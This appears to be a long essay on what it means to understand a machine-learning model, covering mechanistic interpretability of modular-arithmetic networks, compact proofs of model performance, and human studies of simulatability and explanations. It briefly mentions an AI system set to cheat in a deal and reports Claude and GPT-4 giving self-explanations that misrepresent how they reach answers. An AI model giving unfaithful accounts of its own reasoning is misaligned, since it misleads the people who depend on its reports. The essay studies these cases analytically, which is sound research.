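The test measures what a person can do without calculating, because this shows whether she knows which features of the model matter. If she has to run the model for every question, answering one doesn't help her with the next. The test doesn't penalise calculation itself. Some people calculate very quickly, and in parts of physics even experts have to calculate before they know what to expect. De Regt and Dieks also allow other tests of intelligibility, so failing theirs isn't conclusive on its own.

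Being able to run edited copies of a model doesn't guarantee that you'll understand it. Jonas and Kording knew the effect of removing any single transistor from their simulated processor, but this didn't explain how the processor worked.

### Questions that runs can't settle

So far the person with pencil and paper is slow but always gets there. For some questions she doesn't get there at all. Suppose the tiny network accepts any numbers as inputs, including fractions and negative numbers, and someone asks whether its output can ever be greater than 1. She can try a thousand pairs and find none, and the next pair might still do it. To settle the question she has to reason about the formulas. Write *s* for *x*₁ + *x*₂. Then:

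- if *s* is below 0, the output is 0;
- if *s* is between 0 and 1, the output is *s*;
- if *s* is above 1, the output is *s* − 2(*s* − 1), which is 2 − *s*.

The output therefore rises to 1 when *s* is 1 and falls after that, so it is never greater than 1 for any of the infinitely many inputs these three lines cover.

Many of the questions people care about are about whether a model ever does something. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a bank's model ever applies a higher threshold to people born abroad. She can confirm that it does by running the model and finding one clear example, but to rule it out this way she would have to try every possible applicant. With 300 yes-or-no variables, there would be 2³⁰⁰ possible applicants, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

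Even someone with complete access to a system can have difficulty knowing what it will do. Suppose two AI systems make a deal, and each has a full copy of the other, including every weight. If one is set to cheat in a certain situation, the other can find out by running its copy on that situation, but it may not be able to find out everything about the other system this way.

Running a system to see what it will do works for one fully specified situation, given enough computing power. But if each system's behaviour depends on what the other will do, a run of the first has to include a run of the second, which has to include a run of the first, and so on without end. The deal also has to hold in every situation that may come up later. There are far too many of those to run, and perhaps nobody can say exactly which they are.

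Even with a complete list of the model's outputs, a person would still have to decide which ones count as cheating. Cheating may have no precise definition, or its definition may depend on consequences years later, which running a copy of the model doesn't show.

No explanation of a model defines cheating or unfairness, but an explanation can still help someone answer a vague question about them in a way that a list of outputs doesn't. A person who learns that a model has a step that raises the threshold for applicants born abroad can judge that step unfair without having defined unfairness in advance. With only the list, she would have to judge an enormous number of separate decisions.

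These replies count against the idea that anyone who can run a model can answer what-if questions about it, though they don't refute the view that understanding is the ability to answer such questions. Someone who runs a model can answer one fully specified question with each run. The questions that matter are often about whole classes of inputs, and they can answer those only if they find a way to avoid running the model on every input.

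### Following rules without grasping them

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with an English rule book for handling Chinese symbols. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes and passes out the ones the rules prescribe. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle used this thought experiment to argue that running a program is not enough to make a computer understand a language. Philosophers still dispute that conclusion, but whether or not it is right, the man in the room resembles the person who fills in the table, because both follow every rule correctly without knowing what the rules achieve together.

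The comparison is inexact because the man in the room fails to understand Chinese, while the question about the applicant is whether she understands the model, which corresponds to the rule book. He could learn a lot about the book without learning any Chinese, such as the fact that one chapter is needed only for the last symbol in a question. So the room supports only the claim that a person can carry out a procedure perfectly without grasping what it does or why it works.

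Some of Searle's critics said that the man is only part of a larger system, including the book, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the book and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word. He seems to be right, at least about memorising. Anyone can learn the tiny network's three formulas in a minute, but although she no longer needs to look at the page, she is no closer to seeing what *h*₂ is for. Wilkenfeld's fellow student, who memorised a whole proof for an exam, was in a similar position.

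Whether practice leads to understanding is harder to judge. After a few hundred runs, most people would stop calculating and just answer "one is on, so 1". Many of them would have noticed the pattern by then and could put it into words. But people can also become fast and reliable without understanding what they're doing. Many adults, for example, do long division without mistakes but couldn't say why it works.

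You can test what someone has gained from practice by changing the rules. If the 2 becomes a 1, someone who has only become faster will give the old answers or go back to calculating, while someone who has worked out what *h*₂ does will adjust at once. So practice has led to understanding if the person can now handle cases they haven't practised. Running a model yourself many times can produce that understanding, but it isn't guaranteed to, and it isn't possible for a model with 124 million weights.

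### 12,769 traces or one formula

Researchers have worked out how a small network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. It has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs and, going by the sizes that Nanda and colleagues give for its parts, roughly 225,000 weights. At one operation a second, a person would need about five days to trace the network's computation for one input and about 180 years to trace it for all of them. She could then prove exactly how often the network is right, but she might still have no idea how it adds.

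Nanda and colleagues' account fits in a few lines. For each of its five values of *k*, with *w* = 2π*k*/113 as before, the network combines the sines and cosines of *wa* and *wb* like this:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

It then compares the result with every candidate answer *c*:

cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) = cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc*

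The score of *c* is approximately a weighted sum of these last cosines, one for each *k*:

score(*c*) ≈ Σ *αₖ* cos *wₖ*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

Anyone who can read this formula can see some of its consequences without calculating. For example, *a* and *b* appear only as a sum, so if *a* goes up by 1 and *b* goes down by 1, every candidate keeps the same score, or nearly the same, since the formula is an approximation. A reader could also find this in the traces, but only by thinking to compare the right ones.

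The formula also matches the network's internal steps. Nanda and colleagues picked out ten directions in the network's activity, a sine and a cosine for each *k*, from which the network computes its scores. Along one of them they measured 44.6 cos *wa* cos *wb* − 43.6 sin *wa* sin *wb*. The two coefficients are nearly equal, as the first identity requires. Along each of the ten directions, a single sine or cosine of the sum accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the error on new pairs fell to about a fifth of its previous value.

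Nanda and colleagues then used their account of the network to explain a change during training that its outputs alone hadn't explained. The network soon got every pair in its training data right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it fairly suddenly began to get the rest right too, which researchers call "grokking". Since Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies mattered, they could measure throughout training how well the network did with only those frequencies and how well it did without them. Both measures changed steadily well before the jump. The network had been building up the trigonometric method while it still relied on memorised answers, and the jump came as training removed the memorised part. Without the account, someone with complete traces from every stage of training would have had all the data for this discovery but wouldn't have known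 what to measure.

#### What the formula leaves out

Nanda and colleagues describe what goes into the network's layer of 512 middle units and what comes out, but not how the layer turns one into the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) sets out to fill this gap. Yip and colleagues call the obvious fallback, running the layer on every possible input and recording the results, a "null interpretation", which provides no understanding of how the layer works.

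Yip and colleagues studied similar networks that add modulo 59, giving the remainder after the sum is divided by 59. The middle layer of these networks has to double an angle. They found that it does this roughly as students estimate the area under a curve, by adding up thin rectangles. Each unit contributes one rectangle, and the exact area is ⅔ cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), the cosine that the network needs for its scores. With this account, they could put an upper limit on the layer's error without running it on every pair of numbers.

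These networks don't use quite the same algorithm as Nanda and colleagues' network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* recounts researchers' finding that changing the training settings could lead to a qualitatively different mechanism for the same task. In the networks that Yip and colleagues studied, the scores also depend on the difference between *a* and *b*, so moving 1 from one number to the other does change the scores. Both kinds of network nearly always give the right remainder, so a person who ran them and wrote down only their answers couldn't tell the two kinds apart.

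Multiplication shows even more clearly that someone can have all the steps of a computation and still miss the method. Networks can also learn to multiply two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime. Earlier researchers looked in these networks for a few key frequencies, like those in the adding network, but found a dense mixture of all frequencies. This suggested that the networks multiplied by a different and less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the mixture was an artefact of using mathematical tools suited to addition. Tools suited to multiplication reveal a few clean frequencies and show that the network multiplies by adding exponents.

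Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, one can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. Anyone could have inspected the weights of the multiplying networks and produced as many traces as they liked, but researchers lacked a description in which the steps made sense.

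### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

If a complete set of traces is a proof that takes no understanding to produce, someone's understanding might show in how much they can shorten it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measurement in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. For each network, they then wanted to prove that it was right on at least a certain percentage of all inputs.

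They first reverse engineered one of the networks and checked that the others worked the same way. The network gives each of the four numbers a weight, called attention, and copies the number with the most attention. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. You can infer from this, without running the network, that 60, 59, 59, 59 should be a harder input than 60, 12, 7, 3, because the three 59s together get nearly as much attention as the 60.

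Gross and colleagues then wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees. The table shows three of these strategies, with figures averaged over the 151 networks. The times for doing the calculations by hand again assume one operation a second.

| Proof | What it assumes about the network | Operations | Time by hand | Guaranteed share of right answers | Unexplained dimensions |
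| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ | 4.5 million years | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | It consists of separate paths that one can analyse one by one | 2²⁵ | About a year | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | Also that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2²¹ | 24 days | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, which is nearly 17 million. The cubic proof checks fewer inputs by using the fact that the network averages over the numbers it attends to. For example, the network must be right on the input 50, 7, 33, 20 if it is right on every input that uses only these numbers, has at most three different ones, includes 50, and ends in 20. So the proof needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. The sub-cubic proof goes further by grouping together all numbers well below the largest. Since these numbers get little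 attention, it checks only the worst case in each group.

The last column is Gross and colleagues' measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the quantities one would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour in full, if the proof's assumptions about the network's structure are correct. Brute force runs the model on every input and leaves everything to look up, which means the score of each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ (about a billion) quantities. Across the 102 strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer quantities to look up.

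Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation isn't perfectly faithful to the network. Wherever the two differ, the proof has to assume that the difference does as much damage as possible. Gross and colleagues found that when a network matched one of their simplifications more closely, the guarantee tended to be stronger for a proof of the same length.

The strength of the guarantee can understate an explanation's accuracy. Small errors in different parts of a network may mostly cancel out, but unless someone can show that this happens, the proof has to add up the worst cases. Gross and colleagues found that this could make a guarantee worthless even when the actual error was small. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. A weak guarantee may therefore mean that an explanation is wrong, or only that the network is noisy. Gross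 and colleagues also acknowledge that their proofs brought no qualitatively new insights into how the networks work.

#### Later proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used the method on a real disagreement between two research groups, about networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. For five objects there are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 pairs. Wu and colleagues proposed an explanation that takes in findings from both groups, and tested it with a program that works roughly as follows:

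1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair, it works out how far the right answer is ahead of its closest rival in the idealised network.
3. It works out how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is too big for that difference to overturn.

The program doesn't rely on the explanation being true, so its guarantee holds even if the explanation is false, but the guarantee will be weak. With Wu and colleagues' explanation, the program ran three times as fast as brute force, and for 45% of the networks it guaranteed that at least 95% of answers were right. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. This is good evidence that Wu and colleagues' explanation is more complete, though more than half of the networks still had no guarantee that strong.

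In all this work, people had to devise a new proof by hand for each kind of model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this. A crosscoder is a tool that describes the activity in many layers of a network at once as a combination of learned features. The paper shows how one could in principle turn any crosscoder into a proof, and it uses the proof's length to measure how good the understanding behind it is. The proof treats each unit in a layer as if it responded to one feature at a time, but in a small language model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature made up only about 30% of the total on average. Training the crosscoder differently raised this to 80% with a modest loss of accuracy. So far, the method gives useful guarantees only for single layers, not for a whole model.

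#### Whose understanding does a short proof measure?

A proof of two million operations is short for a computer but too long for a person to read comfortably. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) recommends short descriptions as a goal for explanations, but concedes that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power and are a poor model of people.

Each of Gross and colleagues' proofs combines a calculation on the network's weights, which produces a number such as 70.2%, with a general argument that, for any network of this type, the number can't be higher than the true share of right answers. Nearly all of a proof's length is in the calculation, so that is what they measure. But a person could carry out the calculation by hand for 24 days, get 70.2%, and know no more about the network than someone who had filled in a table of its outputs. The understanding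 comes from the argument, which explains why it is safe to skip the other inputs. To find out whether a particular person has that understanding, one would have to ask her something the calculation doesn't cover, such as which shortcuts would fail if the network sometimes gave more attention to smaller numbers.

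## Does being able to predict a model show that you understand it?

The most common way to find out whether people understand a model is to ask them to predict its output. In these tests of simulatability, researchers show people some explanations, give them new inputs, and count how often they correctly guess what the model will output. These tests are appealing because each new input is a what-if question about the model.

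### The standard experiment

Write *f*(*x*) for the model's output on an input *x*, and *h*(*x*) for a person's guess at that output. Over *n* new inputs, her accuracy is the share of guesses that match:

accuracy = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*h*(*xᵢ*) = *f*(*xᵢ*)]

Here 1[…] is 1 if the two agree and 0 if they don't. A guess counts as correct if it matches the model, even when the model is wrong. The contribution of the explanations is then

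gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Suppose people who saw 16 decisions by the bank's model can predict 65% of its decisions on new applicants, while people who also saw explanations of those 16 decisions can predict 75%. The explanations improved accuracy by 10 percentage points. The comparison with the first group is essential because people can learn a lot about a model just from examples of what it does.

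Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe several other ways such an experiment can mislead. If people predict the same inputs that the explanations were about, the explanations may reveal the answers. If people can skip hard cases, their scores will be inflated. People may also score well because they already know the task. Suppose the bank's model correctly predicts who will repay for 90% of applicants. A loan officer who always knew who would repay could predict the model's output 90% of the time without learning anything about the model. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs so that their models were right on half of them. On inputs chosen this way, the loan officer would predict the model correctly only 50% of the time.

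### What people could predict

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested two features that people commonly associate with an understandable model: few variables and visible workings. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two variables (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and the researchers either showed or hid the weights. On ordinary apartments, all four groups saw the same facts and predicted prices, so any difference between them had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

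In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw two variables with their weights were best at predicting the model's price. People who saw all eight weights did worst, although they had everything they needed to calculate that price exactly. So seeing the weights helped only when there were few of them.

The experiment also included an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction for this apartment was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In the fourth experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when people saw a note that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the weights had distracted them from the apartment itself. A presentation can therefore help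 people predict a model but make them worse at noticing when it goes wrong.

Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation with 32 students who had taken a computer science or statistics course. One model predicted from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year, and another classified film reviews as positive or negative. In half of the experiment, students studied 16 examples, predicted the model's outputs for new inputs, studied the same examples with explanations, and predicted again. In the other half, they saw an input with its output and predicted the model's output for a changed version of that input. The table combines both halves.

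| Explanation | What the student sees | Gain on income records | Gain on film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | Weights for the most important variables or words | 11.3 points | 1.0 |
| Anchor | A short rule that nearly always leads to the same output | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Prototype | A similar case, with the features that make it similar | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Decision boundary | A series of small changes that reverses the output | 5.3 | −1.9 |
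| Composite | A combination of the other four | 0.3 | 3.8 |

Only LIME on income records gave a clear gain in this table. Prototypes also helped by 9.5 points when Hase and Bansal looked only at predictions about changed inputs. Either gain could be due to chance, because Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons at the 5% level, which would produce about one "significant" result even if no explanation helped. The margins of error were around 9 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a useful gain of 5 points.

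One of their examples shows that an explanation can be short and accurate but still not help. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the Anchor explanation was the single word "bittersweet". Students then had to predict the model's output for a version that began "A teary film" and had two other changes. The rule covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help them predict the new output. Adding information by combining explanations produced no clear gain either.

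### Understanding without predicting

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave people a much better chance to learn. Its 173 participants worked with models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. After guessing how the model classified a review, they could edit the text and watch the model's confidence change as they typed. On average, each person saw the model's output for about 225 different texts. During training, some also saw highlighted words as explanations.

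One of the models was linear, meaning that it gave every word a weight and added up the weights. Many researchers regard such models as easy to understand. People who saw the weights correctly predicted 54.5% of the model's verdicts, against 53.1% for people who saw no explanations. Both figures are close to chance, and the difference between them is well within the margin of error. This is stronger evidence about simplicity than the result with eight variables, because here people could experiment freely. The likely reason is Lipton's, that a weighted sum can have too many weights for a person to work through.

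The participants also had to edit new reviews, without explanations, so as to lower the model's confidence in its verdict, and without changing the guest's opinion of the hotel. Here explanations made a difference. People who had seen the linear model's weights lowered its confidence by 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 for those who hadn't, though the margin of error on this difference just included zero. The results were clearer for BERT, a neural network that processes language. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT and showed some participants its highlights and a list of its 40 most telling words:

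| Participants who worked with BERT | Verdicts predicted | Average drop in BERT's confidence | Verdicts reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanations | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| Highlights and word list from the imitator | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

People with the word list were no better than the others at predicting BERT's output, which is the usual test of understanding, but they could change that output far more often. Both groups had the same live feedback, so trial and error doesn't explain the difference.

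One explanation is that the two tasks need different knowledge. A person has to weigh all the words in the review against one another to predict the verdict, but she can weaken it if she knows a few words that matter and which way they push. Similarly, if the loan applicant knows that debt lowers her score but can't calculate by how much, she can say what would improve her chances, but she can only guess the decision if her score is close to the threshold. She has some understanding by De Regt and Dieks's test, which is whether someone can recognise consequences without exact calculation.

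The edits may not show much understanding. About one in five used words from the list, and someone can swap in those words without any idea why BERT responds to them. But people did learn something about the model, and the prediction scores didn't reflect it. A low score can also come from poor memory. Hase and Bansal's students couldn't look back at the examples while predicting, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

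### When a model explains itself

Language models can produce explanations of their own answers in plain English. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could use these explanations to predict the model's answers to related questions. They call this counterfactual simulatability.

When someone asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca, it answered "yes". It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where pork is not commonly eaten, and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader would expect it also to answer "yes" when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered "no". The explanation was coherent and mostly sensible, but it misled people about the model.

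Chen and colleagues' procedure works like this:

1. A language model writes related questions that the explanation might help with.
2. People decide what answer the explanation implies for each question. They may use common sense, and they set aside questions for which it implies no answer.
3. The original model answers the remaining questions, which form the set *C*.

Precision is the share of these questions that the model answers as people expected:

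precision = (1/|*C*|) Σ 1[*h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)], summed over the questions *x* in *C*

Generality measures how varied the questions are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between two questions in *C*

Suppose an explanation implies answers to six of ten related questions, and the model gives the expected answer to five of those six. Precision is 5/6, or 83%. If the six questions have an average similarity of 0.3, generality is 1 − 0.3, or 0.7. An explanation that mentions only pork in Muslim countries would tend to score lower on generality than one about meat in general, because it implies answers to fewer kinds of question. The two measures were unrelated, so an explanation that covered a wider range of questions was no more likely to be right about them.

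On yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Whether the model wrote the explanation before or after its answer made little difference. These models are now old, so the figures don't show how well current models explain themselves.

The precision scores are also less impressive than they seem, because they don't measure how much the explanations improved predictions. Chen and colleagues report that the models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If the related questions were about as difficult, someone who ignored the explanations but knew the right answers would have predicted the models' answers about 76% of the time, compared with the average precision of 80%. However, the explanations did carry some information about the models' answers. When Chen and colleagues made the models argue for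 an answer they hadn't chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

### Language models as test subjects

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use models in place of human participants. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, trained one network to imitate a model with the help of explanations and another without them, then measured the benefit of the explanations as the difference between the two networks' scores. Others give the prediction test to a language model. In *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a language model receives a description of the task and examples of another model's outputs with explanations, then predicts that model's outputs on new texts. The main experiment covered 24,560 combinations of models, data and explanations and cost about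 seven dollars.

There was some reason to think that language models could stand in for people. Chen and colleagues had people and GPT-4 judge what explanations implied, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 agreed with people at 0.49, and people agreed with one another at 0.50. *ConSim* still presents language models as an approximation that could guide later studies with people but doesn't replace them.

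*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) repeated and extended the *ConSim* experiments and found two problems. In the first set of tests, a language model had to predict how another model would classify texts, such as biographies by occupation or reviews by whether they were positive. It was right more than 70% of the time on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, without any explanations or examples of the other model's behaviour.

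Poché and colleagues had already balanced the inputs as Hase and Bansal recommend, so giving the correct answer every time would have scored only 50%. The other 20 points had to come from inputs that the classifier got wrong, so the language model made at least 40% of the same mistakes. This is plausible if the same texts are hard for both models to classify. The shared mistakes also mean that balancing the inputs doesn't fully remove the advantage of knowing the task.

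Adding explanations usually raised the scores only a little. One method linked the class "dentist" to words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another offered "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as a concept that counted against that class. The two methods got the same average score. Explicitly telling the language model to simulate another model generally made the scores worse.

The usual remedy is to hide the class names, so that the language model has to predict "Class_0" instead of "surgeon". Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then score well just by revealing the names. They invented one that only pairs "Class_0" with the concept "surgeon". It contains no information about how the classifier works, yet it beat every real method they compared it with. Once the language model knew what "Class_0" stood for, it could classify the texts itself.

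Poché and colleagues do not conclude that language models ignore explanations. The gains were clearest when the task was hard, such as telling anger from annoyance, and one of the four language models they tested didn't fit the general pattern. Even so, their results make both high and low scores difficult to interpret. When class names are visible, a small gain may mean that the explanation is uninformative, or that the language model could predict well without it. A large gain with hidden names may mean only that the explanation revealed them. A ranking of explanation methods based on such scores is therefore weak evidence about which methods help people.

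This is less of a problem for the experiments with people. Most people can't tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, so they couldn't predict Arora and colleagues' models just by doing the task well. But an experienced loan officer might predict the bank's model, including some of its mistakes, in much the same way as the language models did. Replacing the loan applicant with a language model also calls for caution, because a language model may have no trouble with a letter that refers to (income − debt)/√2, and its success wouldn't show that she could use the letter.

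### Predicting without understanding

Someone who knows the task can predict a model without understanding it. An extreme example is Claude's false explanation that it adds 36 and 59 by carrying the one. A user who believes this explanation will still correctly predict the answer, 95, and every other sum that Claude gets right, so it has perfect precision on these sums.

Someone can also predict a model by learning a simpler copy of it. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT, and it matched BERT's classifications on 88.2% of a large set of hotel reviews. A person patient enough to memorise the linear model's weights could predict BERT far better than any group in the experiment did. She would know something about which words affect BERT's classifications, and the copy's word list did help people change them. But she would know very little about how BERT combines words,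 and she would be wrong to conclude that it adds up a fixed weight for each one.

Predicting a model well doesn't seem to be the same as understanding it. A person can predict Claude's sums just by knowing arithmetic, and would predict the same answers from a pocket calculator. Prediction could still be a good test of understanding, but researchers have been asking people to predict the wrong things. The most useful inputs for this test are those where the model's output differs from the truth, or from what an informed person would expect. In the pneumonia case, a doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous would expect the model to give an asthmatic patient a high risk, but it gives a low one. She could predict the low score only if she had learned something about this particular model. Poché and colleagues likewise recommend using more of the inputs that the model gets wrong.

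Even a perfect score on such inputs would show only that someone can predict the model's outputs. To test whether they understand how the model produces those outputs, researchers would also have to ask about changes to its parts, such as the change from 2 to 1 in the tiny network.

### The feeling of having understood

People can overestimate how well they understand something, which is the main reason not to rely on asking them, though asking would be much easier than testing their predictions. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described this "illusion of explanatory depth" in 2002. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), they found that people feel they know how things like bicycles and zips work until someone asks them for a detailed explanation, and then become much less confident. *Irresponsible Counselors* also describes a similar result from a study by Chromik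 and colleagues, in which people who had seen supposedly understandable explanations of a model felt that they understood it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

Several of the experiments above included similar comparisons. Hase and Bansal asked their students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. The combined explanations were among the highest rated but produced no clear gain in accuracy. A student's rating of an explanation also didn't predict whether she would get the next question right. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in her chance of being correct, so a modest connection is still possible, as Hase and Bansal acknowledge.

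Chen and colleagues asked people to rate how factually correct and coherent the language models' explanations were. The ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02). The raters agreed with one another much more (about 0.38), so careless rating can't fully explain the low correlation. If companies train language models by rewarding explanations that people like, they may get explanations that are more convincing but no better for predicting what the model will do.

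However, people's impressions aren't always wrong. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared four types of explanation and found that people thought an explanation was easy to understand when they had understood what it stated. For example, they found a description of the model's architecture hard and did badly on questions about it. The results probably differ because this study asked about the content of the explanation, while the others asked people to go beyond it. The applicant born abroad understood every word of the bank's letter about her debt, but she wrongly assumed that paying off 3 would be enough, which the letter didn't state.

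If this is right, people need to know what an explanation leaves out. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes identifying what an explanation leaves unspecified and adding a second explanation to prevent misunderstandings. Asking people to predict a model's decisions could also teach them as well as test them. If the bank lets the applicant try out smaller debts on a web page, it could ask her to guess each decision before showing it, so that she finds out what she has misunderstood.

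## Do different people need different explanations?

A bank could explain its decisions to every applicant in the same way, or adapt the explanation to each of them. Adapting it is worth the trouble only if people differ in which explanation helps them most, and an experiment can test this. Suppose the bank tries two letters on applicants and on its own analysts. One states the rule in terms of income and debt, and the other in terms of *v*, the variable that the analysts use every day. Everyone then predicts the model's decisions on new cases. Here are three invented sets of results, as percentages of correct predictions:

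| Result | Applicants: income and debt | Applicants: *v* | Analysts: income and debt | Analysts: *v* | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analysts do better with either letter | 70 | 50 | 90 | 70 | Income and debt for everyone |
| The choice of letter matters more to applicants | 80 | 40 | 90 | 85 | Income and debt for everyone |
| Each group does better with a different letter | 80 | 40 | 75 | 90 | A different letter for each group |

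Statisticians measure how far the benefit of a letter depends on the group by subtracting one group's gain from the other's:

interaction = (applicants' gain from the income-and-debt letter) − (analysts' gain from it)

The interaction is 0, 35 and 55 points in the three cases. An interaction of 35 points is large, but the bank still has no reason to write a second letter, because the same letter is best for both groups. People need different explanations only if the explanation that works best differs between them.

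Variation in how much an explanation helps different kinds of people is also hard to detect. An experiment that can measure an explanation's average gain to within 10 points can measure the difference in gain between two equal halves of its participants only to within 20. Hase and Bansal's experiment had 32 students, too few to measure even the average gains precisely, so a study of that size could miss a very large difference between two kinds of student.

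### AI students and other people

*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) proposed giving the same explanation to engineers and to people who only ride in self-driving cars, to see whether their backgrounds affect how they perceive it. In *The Who in XAI* (2024), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues ran such an experiment with 96 students on an AI course and 83 online workers who knew nothing about AI or programming. All participants were 25 or younger, and the two groups had similar levels of education.

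Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that moved in exactly the same way but came with different comments:

- **Reasons** for each move, in plain English.
- **Announcements** of each move, such as "I will move right".
- **Numbers** without labels. These were the program's estimates of how good each possible move was, but nobody told the participants that.

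They then ranked the robots on five questions. In the table, "level" means that there was no statistically clear difference.

| Ranked by | AI students | People without an AI background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How understandable the comments were | Reasons, announcements, numbers | Reasons and announcements level, then numbers |
| Confidence in the robot | Reasons, then the other two level | Reasons and announcements level, then numbers |
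| Willingness to give it a second chance | Reasons, then the other two level | Reasons and announcements level, then numbers |
| Intelligence | Reasons, numbers, announcements | All three level |
| Friendliness | Reasons, announcements, numbers | Reasons, announcements, numbers |

Background affected the rankings. On understandability, the AI students had almost nine times the others' odds of ranking the numbers higher, while the others had about three times the AI students' odds of ranking the announcements higher. But reasons did at least as well as anything else in both groups on every question, so a designer relying on these rankings could give everyone reasons.

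The rankings are also poor evidence of understanding. One student wrote that the robot with the numbers clearly had an algorithm that worked, but admitted not knowing what it would do next. Some people in the other group thought the robot must be intelligent because they couldn't understand its numbers. A small minority of the students worked out that each number stood for a move and that the robot chose the highest, and their training probably helped them do so. But the experiment didn't test whether either group could predict the robot's moves.

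### Experts who misread their own charts

Researchers tested whether training in AI is enough to make explanations understandable by showing 197 people with machine learning experience the kinds of charts their profession uses. Each person studied charts about a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. Some saw charts of a model that adds up one curve per variable, and others saw charts that SHAP produced for a more complex model.

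Only 5.6% of participants could accurately say what the scores on the charts for single predictions measured, and 54.6% didn't understand those charts at all. The researchers showed about half of the participants charts with the variable names rearranged, so that the least important variables appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not clearly more likely to voice a suspicion about it or less willing to put it into use.

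People who had used machine learning for longer, or who used it more in their daily work, answered more of the multiple-choice questions about the charts correctly. Participants' answers to the background questions together accounted for about 27% of the variation in scores. More experienced people were also more reluctant to deploy the model. But one participant with four years' experience saw no red flags in the rearranged charts, while another with two months' experience worried about a strange spike in the model's treatment of people aged about 35 to 39.

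Participants also did better with the additive model's charts than with SHAP's, so a better chart can help people who share a profession without being tailored to each person. The researchers analysed experience and chart type separately, so the results don't show whether beginners and veterans need different charts.

Experienced people may also need basic instruction. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes interviews with ten practitioners who tried a new tool on a practical task. Most used it successfully to answer questions, although they struggled with background ideas such as how common each class is overall. The interviews were meant to find out which format they preferred, but they often used all the formats and asked to switch between them. Since one person may want several formats in a single session, looking for the right format for each person may be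 the wrong goal.

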